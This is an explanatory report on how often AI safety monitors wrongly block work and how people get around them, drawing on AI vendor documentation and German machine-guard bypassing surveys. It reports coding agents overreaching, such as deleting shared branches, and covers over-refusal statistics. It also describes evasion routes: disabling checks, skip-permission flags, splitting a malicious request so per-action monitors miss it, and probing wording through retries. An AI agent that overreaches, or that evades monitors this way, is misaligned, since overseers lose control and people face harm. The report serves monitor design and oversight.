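# Operator circumvention and displacement when AI safety monitors block too often

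## How monitors block and how people get around them

An AI safety monitor is an automated component, often an AI model, that checks the requests or actions of another AI system and reacts when one of them looks dangerous. Companies that develop AI models run monitors on their own services to keep people from getting help with weapons or hacking. Firms that use those models run monitors too, mostly to keep an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, step by step) from deleting the wrong database or sending confidential files to strangers. Some monitors only keep a record, but others can stop the work, which gives the people they stop a reason to get around them.

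Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four places where a monitor can run: the user's request, the tool call, the tool's response and the model's final answer. A tool call is an agent's attempt to do something outside the conversation, such as running a command or fetching a web page, and the tool's response is whatever comes back. The location matters to the user because a check on the request stops them before any work exists, while a check on a tool call can stop an agent an hour into a job, with half the files changed.

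Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, runs monitors of both sorts. On its model Fable 5, classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) screen for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic re-routes it to Opus 5, a capable model that can give a malicious user less help. Users can turn off this re-routing. Anthropic says a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user acts, for example by editing the message and trying again.

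Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a monitor checks the tool calls made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the engineer can review afterwards. Most other actions, from shell commands to web requests, go to a classifier before they run. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower second pass reasons through whatever the first pass flagged, to weed out false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a refusal, a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. The agent therefore deals with the block first,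 while the engineer sees a notification and has nothing to do if the agent finds another way.

### What each authority level does to the person

The burden on a person whose work looks suspicious depends on the monitor's *authority level*, meaning whether it may log the action, flag it, block it, or escalate it to someone who decides.

A monitor that logs records an entry and lets the work continue. The person notices at most a short delay, since Microsoft says its checks add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each place they scan. Hardly anyone evades a log for convenience, but people who fear whoever reads it might.

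Flagging means alerting someone when suspicious activity is detected. Microsoft offers a setting called "annotate", which reports flagged content to the firm's application without filtering it. The report is a flag if the application shows it to a person, and a log if the application only stores it. A warning is a *soft stop* when it goes to the person doing the work and that person can dismiss it and proceed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company built for a model that works alone for very long periods. The monitor reviews the whole course of a session, pauses it when something looks wrong and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

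Blocking an action means preventing it. A *hard stop* is a block that the blocked person cannot lift alone, though vendors and hospitals also use "hard" for weaker restrictions. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues, 2021) applies "hard-stop" to any alert in a medical record system that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. Clicking "yes" can be enough to clear such an alert, which makes it a soft stop under the stricter definition.

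Claude Code has the same ambiguity. Engineers can lift many of its blocks themselves, by approving the action in a list of recent refusals or by explicitly telling the agent that it may go ahead. Anthropic deliberately keeps the second route narrow. A message that says only "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a code repository) does not lift the block, because the engineer must also name the branch. The classifier should never approve what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls "hard denies", which mainly cover sending code or secrets outside the firm. But the same announcement gives users two ways to proceed anyway, leaving auto mode or running the command themselves, so the engineer can get around a block that the agent cannot. The firm's administrators can make this harder by adding a rule that forbids the command in every mode, though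 the engineer may still be able to type it into an ordinary terminal.

When a monitor escalates, a person makes the decision and the work waits for the answer. The result depends largely on who that person is. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking for approval from the user, who wants the work finished. A bank might send the same case to a security team with no stake in the deadline, and then how angry people get depends on the length of that team's queue. An unattended run may have nobody to ask, in which case the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the work, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

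### Who the monitor works for

The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the overseen system and wants its work done. A *principal* is a party whose instructions the monitor should serve. Most monitors have several principals, who disagree about what the monitor is for. The AI provider wants misuse stopped. The deploying firm pays for the model to get work done. A regulator wants a record to inspect, and a monitor that logs everything and blocks nothing might fully satisfy the regulator.

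This kind of disagreement also arises without AI. The law that Blackburn and colleagues studied capped a patient's first opioid prescription at five days' supply for acute pain and seven after surgery, and many hospitals wrote the cap into their prescribing software. Administrators wanted compliance, while prescribers wanted to treat pain and had to do so through screens that someone else had configured with the law in mind.

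A further difficulty with AI monitors is that the party able to turn them off is often one of the principals, and often the one that loses most from a block. In Microsoft's Foundry, the customer's account owner sets up the controls. For the models Microsoft sells directly, only customers it has approved may turn the content filters off. Short of turning the filters off, customers can still loosen the controls. An agent's controls fully replace those on the underlying model, so a firm can put strict settings on the model and bypass them with looser ones on the agent. A developer can also name a different set of controls in a request, which overrides the standing set for that request.

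Claude Code's auto mode can be turned off at three levels. Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers. A firm's administrators can turn it off for all staff, which brings back manual approval. An individual engineer can leave it with a keystroke, or start a session with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, which removes the prompts and nearly all the checks. Administrators can forbid that option, Anthropic notes, but it is available unless they do.

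The operator loses time to every *wrongful block*, meaning a block on work that would have done no harm, and usually has some authority over the monitor. A manager who must choose between a late release and a looser monitor setting might pick the looser setting without any bad intentions.

### Three ways around a block

Someone who still wants blocked work done can disable or silence the monitor, split the work so that no single piece triggers it, or switch to another tool.

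Users can disable a monitor in its settings, or more subtly, leave it on but make it ineffective. Claude Code users can write standing permissions, such as one that allows any shell command, which would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic suspends rules that broad while auto mode is running. Approving every warning unread has much the same effect, and no vendor can suspend that. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the product, reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were driving its engineers toward skipping the checks altogether. Surveys of machine guards in factories record the same habit.

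Splitting a task into parts works because many monitors judge one action at a time. A person who wants a program that steals passwords can ask for a file reader in one conversation, an encryption routine in a second and an uploader in a third, then assemble the parts. An honest engineer who has learned that the monitor stops bulk deletions may also delete in small batches. Designers respond by having the monitor judge more actions together. Auto mode treats a chain of joined commands as a single action, and OpenAI's monitor follows the whole session, though work spread over separate accounts would probably escape both.

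Leaving the monitored system takes the least skill. If a company's assistant refuses a request, the employee can paste it into a personal account with another provider or do the job by hand. They can also download an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can run on their own hardware, outside the developer's monitoring.

Disabling the monitor and splitting the work are both forms of *circumvention*, in which the person keeps using the monitored system but prevents the monitor from working as intended. A cook who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because toast keeps setting it off is circumventing the alarm. Leaving is *displacement*, in which the work moves somewhere the monitor does not cover, as when a driver speeds on side streets to avoid a speed camera.

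The difference between switching a monitor off and moving work out of its reach matters most to whoever has to find out what happened. Anyone who presses the test button will discover the dead smoke alarm, but the camera still works, and its falling count of offences looks like success. Anthropic offers two exits from its hard denies, one of each kind. Leaving auto mode switches the monitor off, and running the command yourself takes the work out of its reach. Either can be proper when a person has looked at the command and taken responsibility for it, but the monitor's owner can no longer tell those cases from the others.

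### Honest users and people who mean harm

A monitor can block a legitimate user whose request merely resembled something dangerous, or a person who intends harm. The two react differently, so a forecast that treats them as one group will be wrong about both.

Legitimate users want a task done and do not much care how. When a monitor blocks them, they may rephrase, complain, ask for an exception or drop the task. They may also switch the monitor off and leave it off in case later tasks trip it too, which is the most harmful reaction. With coding agents, the danger often comes from the agent rather than from the user, who means no harm. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly against agents that overreach while trying to help and agents that misjudge what they are touching. In one example adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning the copies on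 their own machine, and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server. If an engineer has turned the monitor off after a wrongful block, it cannot stop this kind of mistake.

A person who means harm can learn from a refusal by editing the message and trying again to see which wording passes. Honest users also need to retry, so the provider cannot remove that option for malicious users only. Requiring users to identify themselves separates the two groups more clearly. Anthropic runs a verification programme for people whose defensive security work its safeguards interrupt. Professionals who test clients' systems for weaknesses have far more reason to apply than thieves do.

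Honest and malicious users also pose different risks when they move to an unmonitored model. Honest users bring mostly harmless work, though their new agents may cause accidents, while malicious users bring the harm they intend to do. A thousand honest users leaving could matter less than one malicious user leaving, or more if all thousand run careless agents with access to production systems, so the number of departures alone doesn't show which group poses the greater risk.

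### A software firm with a million tool calls

Suppose a software firm's coding agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a month under a monitor that can block them, like the one in Claude Code. Reading every call, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,800 hours a month, or the full-time work of about seventeen people, so a monitor is more practical. But if nearly all the calls are harmless, the monitor will cause about a thousand unnecessary interruptions a month for every 0.1% of harmless calls it wrongly blocks.

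People at this firm can get around the monitor in all three ways. Administrators can turn it off, and engineers can start a session that skips the checks. Engineers can also give the agent a job in pieces, and some have another coding agent on a private laptop.

If a monitor logs a hundred blocked deletions in a month, the firm still doesn't know whether the files exist. The agents may have found safer routes, in which case the monitor prevented up to a hundred accidents. The engineers may have typed the same commands by hand. Or they may have restarted the jobs in unchecked sessions, where the agents could delete the files and take any other action without being monitored. In that last case, a monitor that only warned might have left the firm safer. The firm needs to know whether the blocks prevented harm or moved it elsewhere, but the log would be the same in all three cases.

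## Working out how often a monitor will block harmless work

When harmful actions are rare, a monitor can let 99.6% of harmless actions through and still be wrong in almost every block it makes, because the 0.4% of harmless actions it blocks can far outnumber the harmful actions it catches.

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that a monitor blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. *Block precision* is the share of blocks that stop a harmful action. It depends on both rates and on what share of actions are harmful, so no vendor can promise it in advance. Engineers mostly experience precision, because they notice the blocks and not the thousands of calls that go through.

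Suppose the monitor has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-positive rate that Claude Code's auto mode had in Anthropic's tests. If 100 of the software firm's 1,000,000 monthly tool calls are harmful, the monitor will stop 83 of them and also block about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless calls. Its precision is therefore about 2%, meaning that an engineer who investigates a block will find that the call was harmless about 49 times out of 50.

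The same monitor has a much higher precision where harm is more common:

| Harmful calls per million | Right blocks | Wrongful blocks | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

Half the blocks would be correct if about one call in 210 were harmful. With only 100 harmful calls in the million, the firm would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.008% to reach the same 50% precision. Catching more of the harmful calls would barely raise precision, since even a monitor that caught all 100 would reach only 2.4%.

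The assumed 100 harmful calls is the least certain number in this calculation, and the firm can't easily check it. Someone who read 10,000 calls at random would find about one harmful call. The 17 harmful calls that the monitor missed are even harder to find, because they are among some 996,000 allowed calls. At ten seconds a call, a reader would need about 160 hours to find one. Developers therefore usually measure misses on a set of actions they already know are harmful.

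### How Anthropic measured its rates

To measure the false-positive rate, Anthropic ran the classifier over 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and adding the second pass cut that to 0.4%, or about 40 calls.

The miss rate comes from 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The first pass missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. The first pass missed 1.8% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the firm, and the full system missed 5.7%.

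A result from only 52 actions is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The true rate could be even higher, because the collection leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. This uncertainty hardly affects a forecast of wrongful blocks, since precision stays near 2% across that range. The false-positive rate matters far more, and it may be different at a bank, where engineers may not work like those at an AI company. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls included the file searches and project edits that skip the classifier. If they didn't, the firm should apply the 0.4% only to calls that the classifier checks.

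In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. To avoid wrongful blocks, a monitor needs to know what the user wanted, but that information also gives it more chances to mistake a harmful action for one the user authorised.

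### Wrongful blocks add up over a session

Even a low false-positive rate per call can interrupt most sessions. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, and a coding agent makes 200 such calls in a session. If errors are independent, the chance that all 200 go through is 0.996^200, or about 45%, so about 55% of sessions have at least one wrongful block. In general, this share is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false-positive rate and N is the number of calls. At the same 0.4% rate, it is 18% for a session of 50 calls and 98% for one of 1,000, so a monitor that people tolerated on short tasks can become a constant nuisance as agents take on longer ones.

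Wrongful blocks are probably not independent. An engineer who works all day on deployment scripts will trip the same rule repeatedly, while a colleague who writes documentation never trips it. The firm's million calls make up 5,000 sessions, which contain about 4,000 wrongful blocks. If the blocks were independent, they would affect about 2,750 sessions. If they came in groups of eight, they would affect only 500, but the people running those sessions would be furious.

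How often the engineer has to step in also depends on how much wrongful blocks bunch together. According to Anthropic, a single wrongful block normally leads the agent to retry once, while three in a row pause the session and bring in the user. If errors were independent, three wrongful blocks in a row would happen about once in 80,000 sessions, or once every sixteen months at this firm. If the monitor instead blocked half of all retries, the firm would see more than 500 such pauses a month at the same overall false-positive rate.

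### When a wrongful block is worth its cost

A monitor with 2% precision can still be worth using. Cooking sets off most smoke alarms more often than fire does, but people keep them because a fire is so much worse than a false alarm. The standard way to compare the two kinds of error is to weight each by the harm it does.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_b the cost of a wrongful block and C_h the cost of harm let through. Allowing the action costs p × C_h on average. Blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_b, since the block wastes something only if the action was harmless. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × C_h is greater than (1 − p) × C_b, which rearranges to:

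p > C_b / (C_b + C_h)

Suppose a wrongful block costs the firm $5 of an engineer's time and a harmful call costs $10,000. The monitor should then block any call with more than about a 0.05% chance of doing harm. The 4,000 wrongful blocks cost $20,000 a month and the 83 correct ones save $830,000. Now suppose a wrongful block ruins an overnight run and costs $50, while good backups limit the average harm to $1,000. The threshold rises to 4.8%, and the wrongful blocks cost $200,000 a month while the correct ones save $83,000. At this precision, the monitor breaks even when a harmful call costs about 48 times as much as a wrongful block.

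That break-even figure is an average over all blocks, whereas the threshold applies to each action, so a monitor can do more good than harm overall and still make thousands of blocks that it shouldn't. Anthropic's two passes show the difference. With the first pass alone, the firm would catch 93 harmful calls and wrongly block 85,000 harmless ones. The second pass removes about 81,000 of those wrongful blocks and lets about ten more harmful calls through. Omitting the second pass would make sense only if letting one harmful call through did more damage than about 7,800 wrongful blocks.

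The formula also works only if p is a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives an action a score of 90%. If only one in 10,000 actions at the firm is harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is about 0.09%, which is above the first threshold and far below the second.

The most serious problem is that the formula ignores how the blocked person reacts. It assumes that a blocked harmful action never happens, and that a wrongful block costs C_b once and changes nothing else. Both assumptions fail if an engineer switches the monitor off after the fourth wrongful block. Later harmful calls then run unchecked, and the block that provoked the engineer cost far more than $5. A threshold that allows for such reactions must also count harm outside the monitor's reach. The error grows with C_h.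 When C_h is enormous, the threshold falls close to zero and following the formula means blocking nearly everything, which gives people the most wrongful blocks to react to.

### Refusal rates at AI providers

Biology is the clearest case of enormous stakes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many of the blocks would be wrong. It accepted frustrating many users because misuse could be catastrophic, which is consistent with the formula. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which eliminated about 85% of the biology-related switches to a weaker model in its tests. Anthropic didn't report how many requests it tested or the miss rate before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or simply became more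 lenient.

There is a firmer figure for an earlier classifier, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a monitor records what it would have done without doing it, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries, against 0.38% for the version that Anthropic described in 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers' own rebuild of the older design refused only 0.073%.

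A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. Some of those were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. Users don't see most of the checking. A low-compute first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful classifier, which allowed nearly all of it.

Developers also partly choose a monitor's refusal rate. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and measured how well each one resisted attack. A developer can lower the refusal rate by blocking less, so the rate means little without evidence of how much harmful use the monitor misses. Testers who tried to extract weapons information from the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

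Rates per query and rates per session are easy to confuse. SecurityWeek reported early usage data in which at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any switch to a weaker model, so up to 5% of sessions included a switch. A monitor that refuses 0.05% of queries would also interrupt about 5% of sessions if each session contained 100 queries, even though the second figure is a hundred times the first.

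Published figures for cybersecurity are vaguer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, but the company doesn't say by how much. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes a later promise from Anthropic that Claude Code users would see around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Without the starting rate, a firm can't use that figure to forecast how many interventions to expect.

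OpenAI also gives few figures. Its developer page, *Cyber Safety*, predicts that its system will re-route a "very small portion of traffic" to an older model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The warning matters for firms that plan to run agents overnight, because the monitor stops the task outright when the agent runs through OpenAI's API.

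### Why borderline test prompts mislead

Researchers who study *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, often test with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. These prompts reveal weaknesses quickly, but they don't show how often ordinary users will be refused.

Suppose one request in 500 is borderline, and a monitor wrongly blocks half of those and one in 10,000 of the rest. A benchmark of borderline prompts would give a false-positive rate of 50%, while the rate in actual traffic would be 0.11%. OpenAI built the safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

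Precision measured on a benchmark also misleads because test sets contain a far larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of AI screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to handle 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. About 61% of its refusals were therefore of toxin stand-ins, but only because these made up half the test set. If one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, the same refusal rates would give a precision of about 0.015%. The number of harmless sequences refused also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.8 refusing 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refusing none.

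Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested ordinary and borderline prompts side by side. They added eleven defences to six small open-weight models and counted refusals of safe requests, both everyday ones from the Open Assistant collection and borderline ones from a benchmark called XSTest. They also measured how many unsafe requests still got an answer. Their results for the Mistral model, counting only full refusals, show how far defences differ:

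| Defence on Mistral | Everyday requests refused | Borderline safe requests refused | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.4% | 28.0% |
| LlamaGuard (a second model checks the answer) | 2.0% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| PPL (a filter for improbable text) | 43.3% | 11.6% | 27.5% |
| Self-Defend (the model examines the request first) | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1.0% |

Self-Defend nearly eliminated unsafe answers by making the model useless for most other purposes. On the Llama model it refused only 4.4% of everyday requests, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-refusal is consistently worse on borderline prompts, but their own figures show that PPL refused everyday requests more often. It refused over 40% of them on all six models, perhaps because real people's messages are messier than benchmark prompts. The researchers still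 recommend PPL as a default for general-purpose assistants, mainly because it takes little compute and doesn't lower scores on maths and reasoning tests. Their refusal figures make that recommendation hard to accept. A firm that tested PPL only on borderline prompts would have underestimated how often it refuses everyday requests by a factor of two to four.

### Errors concentrated in one profession

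The borderline benchmark is the realistic one for some people. A toxicologist routinely asks about poisons, and a penetration tester (someone who breaks into clients' systems with permission) routinely asks about break-ins. An average over all users hides how often these people are blocked. If virology questions made up 0.1% of a provider's traffic, the provider could refuse half of them and still report an overall refusal rate of 0.05%.

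Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which covers penetration testing and developing exploits. The company acknowledges that this second category is part of security professionals' daily work. It also blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Only the benign category, which includes debugging and log analysis, is meant to go through freely.

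Those categories affect what a provider counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Virology is within the biology classifier's scope, so when a vaccine researcher gets a weaker model, the classifier has worked as designed, even though it has wrongly blocked harmless research. A provider's false-positive rate can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the wrongful blocks that specialists encounter.

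Practitioners' accounts are consistent with this, though they are anecdotes from the first days after Fable 5's launch. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying the model refused anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post.

Suppose the software firm has 500 engineers who each account for 2,000 tool calls a month. Spread evenly, the 4,000 wrongful blocks come to eight per engineer, which most people would tolerate. But if three-quarters of them fall on a security team of ten, each member of that team gets 300 a month, or about fourteen every working day. The monitor then wrongly blocks 15% of the team's calls and interrupts almost every long session, though the firm's average is still 0.4%. These ten people also know better than anyone else at the firm how to get around a monitor, and much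 of the work they lose keeps the firm secure.

The firm can find such a team before it lets the monitor block anything. It can set the monitor to log without blocking for a month, then sort the would-be blocks by team and read a sample of them. At a precision of 2%, a sample of 200 would contain about four correct blocks, which is enough to distinguish 2% from 20% but not from 3%.

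## Judging the incentive to bypass before the monitor is installed

The software firm can learn from a month of logging whom a monitor would block, but not which of those people would then bypass it. Factories have the same problem with machine guards, the doors, fences and light barriers that keep hands away from moving parts. Many guards have an *interlock*, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. Workers can bypass some of these switches with a spare key or a strip of tape, and safety engineers have a method for identifying where workers would want to do so.

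The method comes from the Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA), the research institute of DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes a matrix with a row for each task and columns for what a worker would gain by bypassing the guard. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks, adopted the method as guidance for machine designers. The final draft of the standard's current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines "defeat" as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Designers therefore have to plan for workers using coins, string or screwdrivers, but not for determined sabotage.

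### How the matrix works

The assessor examines one guard at a time and lists every task that involves that guard during the machine's life, from setup to clearing faults. Someone who knows how to operate the machine must answer the questions. DGUV's *MaSeM*, a web application that now automates the matrix, has the same requirement.

For each task, the assessor checks whether workers do it in an operating mode meant for that task, and whether they can do it with the guard working. If either answer is no, the incentive is *high* and the assessor can stop there. For example, if nobody can set up a machine with its door closed, workers will run it with the door open, even if the rules forbid it.

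If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines that the guard isn't there and asks what the worker would gain. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists eleven possible gains, including faster work, a better view, less walking and fewer interruptions. The assessor uses the IFA matrix to score each gain as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). A row of zeros means the incentive is *low*, and a single + means it is *present*.

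A low incentive requires no action. If workers bypass the guard anyway, the cause isn't the machine's design. A high incentive means the machine is unsafe and the manufacturer isn't allowed to give it a CE mark, which declares that a product meets European rules. When the incentive is present but not high, DGUV acknowledges that the matrix can't predict whether anyone will act on it. That also depends on how much the guard bothers a particular worker and whether the firm tolerates bypassing.

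The guard as a whole gets the rating of its worst task. DGUV forbids averaging across tasks because a worker who disables a guard for a rare job may never restore it, which could leave everyone unprotected for months after ten minutes of fault clearing.

The remedy depends on whether the machine is being designed, bought or already used. A designer can replace a door with a light curtain where workers reach in often, or let the machine run at a safely limited speed while the door is open for setting up. A buyer should fill in the matrix with the future operators and consider not buying if nobody can fix a bad rating. A firm that already owns the machine can change the way people work on it or, failing that, make rules, which DGUV considers better than nothing. Coded switches and hidden mountings make an interlock harder to bypass but don't reduce the worker's incentive to try.

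### An illustrative matrix for a coding agent's monitor

The ratings below are invented. They apply the IFA's questions to the software firm, where a monitor can block what the coding agents do.

| Task | Possible with the monitor on? | Gain in speed | Fewer interruptions | Incentive to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | Yes | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Debugging | Yes | + | + | Present |
| Security testing | No, it blocks most attack code | not scored | not scored | High |
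| Incident response | Yes, once a colleague approves | ++ | ++ | Present |

Routine edits score zero because this monitor, like Claude Code's, doesn't check changes inside the project folder. Debugging involves more unusual commands, some of which trip the monitor. Incident response means repairing a live service that has failed, and an engineer would gain a great deal by skipping approval while customers are offline.

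The monitor's overall rating is high because of security testing, which only the ten-person security team does. Each member of that team gets 300 wrongful blocks a month. If each block takes five minutes to deal with, switching the monitor off saves each member of the team 25 hours a month and each person outside it about ten minutes.

To redesign the monitor, the firm could give the testers an isolated environment where agents may freely attack dummy systems, much as a machine may be allowed to run slowly with its door open. For incidents, it could appoint an on-call approver who answers within two minutes, or issue time-limited permits.

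The example also shows a weakness in the matrix. Debugging and incident response get the same rating, although operators have far more reason to bypass the monitor during incident response. According to DGUV's own instructions, the likelihood of bypassing an unsuitable guard rises in direct proportion to the benefit, yet one plus leads to the same final rating as a row of double pluses. Tomei recommends scoring each gain and also considering the total, since several small conveniences can add up to a strong incentive. A firm could use the total to decide which task to fix first, but it would have to choose the weights itself.

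### How often workers bypass machine guards

The IFA based the matrix on Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues' (2006) study of German metalworking firms, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*. The researchers asked about 1,000 safety experts for general estimates and collected detailed reports on about 200 machines. In a separate article, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, team members Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) report that 940 questionnaires came back, mostly from inspectors and safety engineers. On average, respondents estimated that workers had permanently bypassed 14% of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%.

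The resulting figure of 37% is widely quoted, but nobody counted the devices. The machine reports can't confirm it, because inspectors filled them in only when they found or were told about a bypassed guard. The reports are more useful for understanding why people bypass guards. Half the machines had a CE mark, so certification had not removed the incentive. Operators also rated bypassing as much less dangerous than inspectors did.

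The IFA ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across many industries. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 839 people answered, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. On average, they estimated that workers bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently, but individual estimates varied widely. The respondents chose to take part, so the average could be too high if the survey attracted people who had seen a lot of bypassing. It could also be too low, since workers have good reason to hide a bypass from a safety officer.

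The two surveys do not show whether bypassing has declined since 2006. The estimates fell from 37% to 27%, and 57.3% of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. But the first survey counted protective devices in metalworking, while the second counted machines in all sectors. The closest match in the second survey is the wood and metal sector, where bypassing affected an estimated 39.6% of machines. If each machine had three devices, workers could have bypassed as few as 13% of devices (one on each affected machine) or as many as 39.6% (all three), so the rate could have fallen steeply or risen slightly.

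Comparisons within the later survey are more informative, because the same people judged different guards and tasks. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, such as interlocked doors, while only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the difference to people finding these devices less of a hindrance. Fault clearance was the most common occasion for bypassing, named by 63.3%, followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). The experts in 2006 had also put troubleshooting first. These results support the matrix's assumption that people bypass the safeguards that get in their way, and suggest that a firm should examine debugging and incident response before routine edits.

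### When managers tolerate bypassing

In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard in their company or one they supervised. Only 16.9% could rule it out. Where superiors had tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere. The share of permanently bypassed machines was 10.9%, against 5.7% elsewhere. Where bypassing was tolerated, 36.8% of respondents said it had caused an accident at some point, compared with 17.9% of other respondents.

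According to Lüken and colleagues, workers bypass guards because it makes the work go faster, and those who suffer no consequences have every reason to do it again.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety across Europe, describes the link between tolerance and accidents as statistically significant. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but there are others. Some respondents oversee several companies, and a consultant with twenty clients is more likely to come across both a tolerant manager and an accident than someone who works in a single plant. An accident can also be how people find out what the manager knew. Company size probably explains part of the difference in bypassing. Respondents in small firms were more likely to report a superior who knew (59.1%, against 45% in large firms), but small firms were also much less likely to take bypassing into account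 when they bought machines.

The survey's breakdown by company size also needs some caution. According to the report, the 18.6% of respondents who found bypassing at least sometimes acceptable all came from small firms, but only 14% of all respondents worked in or for such firms.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a study of interlock bypassing on computer-controlled cutting machines. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing as the norm. The researchers sorted its causes into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing influences, which are roughly what workers believe, what they can do and what happens to them after they bypass. HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent the whole industry.

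Procter, in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, describes why operators bypass guards. He runs a company that makes guards, so he has an interest in blaming bad ones, but the complaints he reports are specific. Metal chips marked the clear panels until operators couldn't see the work. Large or oddly shaped pieces didn't fit behind the guard. Experienced operators knew the dangers and trusted themselves to avoid them by standing back and running the machine slowly, and some thought warning signs were useful only to apprentices. A senior engineer who has deleted old databases for fifteen years might feel the same about a monitor's warning.

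People outside the firm can also set an example of bypassing safeguards. In the DGUV survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff do so during installation or servicing. In several cases, the manufacturer's fitters had explained how to do it, or the machine had arrived with the dummy part used to defeat the switch. A consultant who sets up a coding agent with its checks turned off, just to get a demonstration working, would set a similar example for the customer.

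A firm that wants to know what a "present" rating will lead to should therefore ask about its managers too. For example, it could ask what a team leader would do if they saw an engineer running an unchecked session the night before a release. If the honest answer is "nothing", the firm should treat "present" as "high". Among the DGUV respondents, 66.9% thought a clear commitment from management was especially effective at preventing bypassing, and 72.4% thought the same of smarter safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part.

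### Testing the method in four factories

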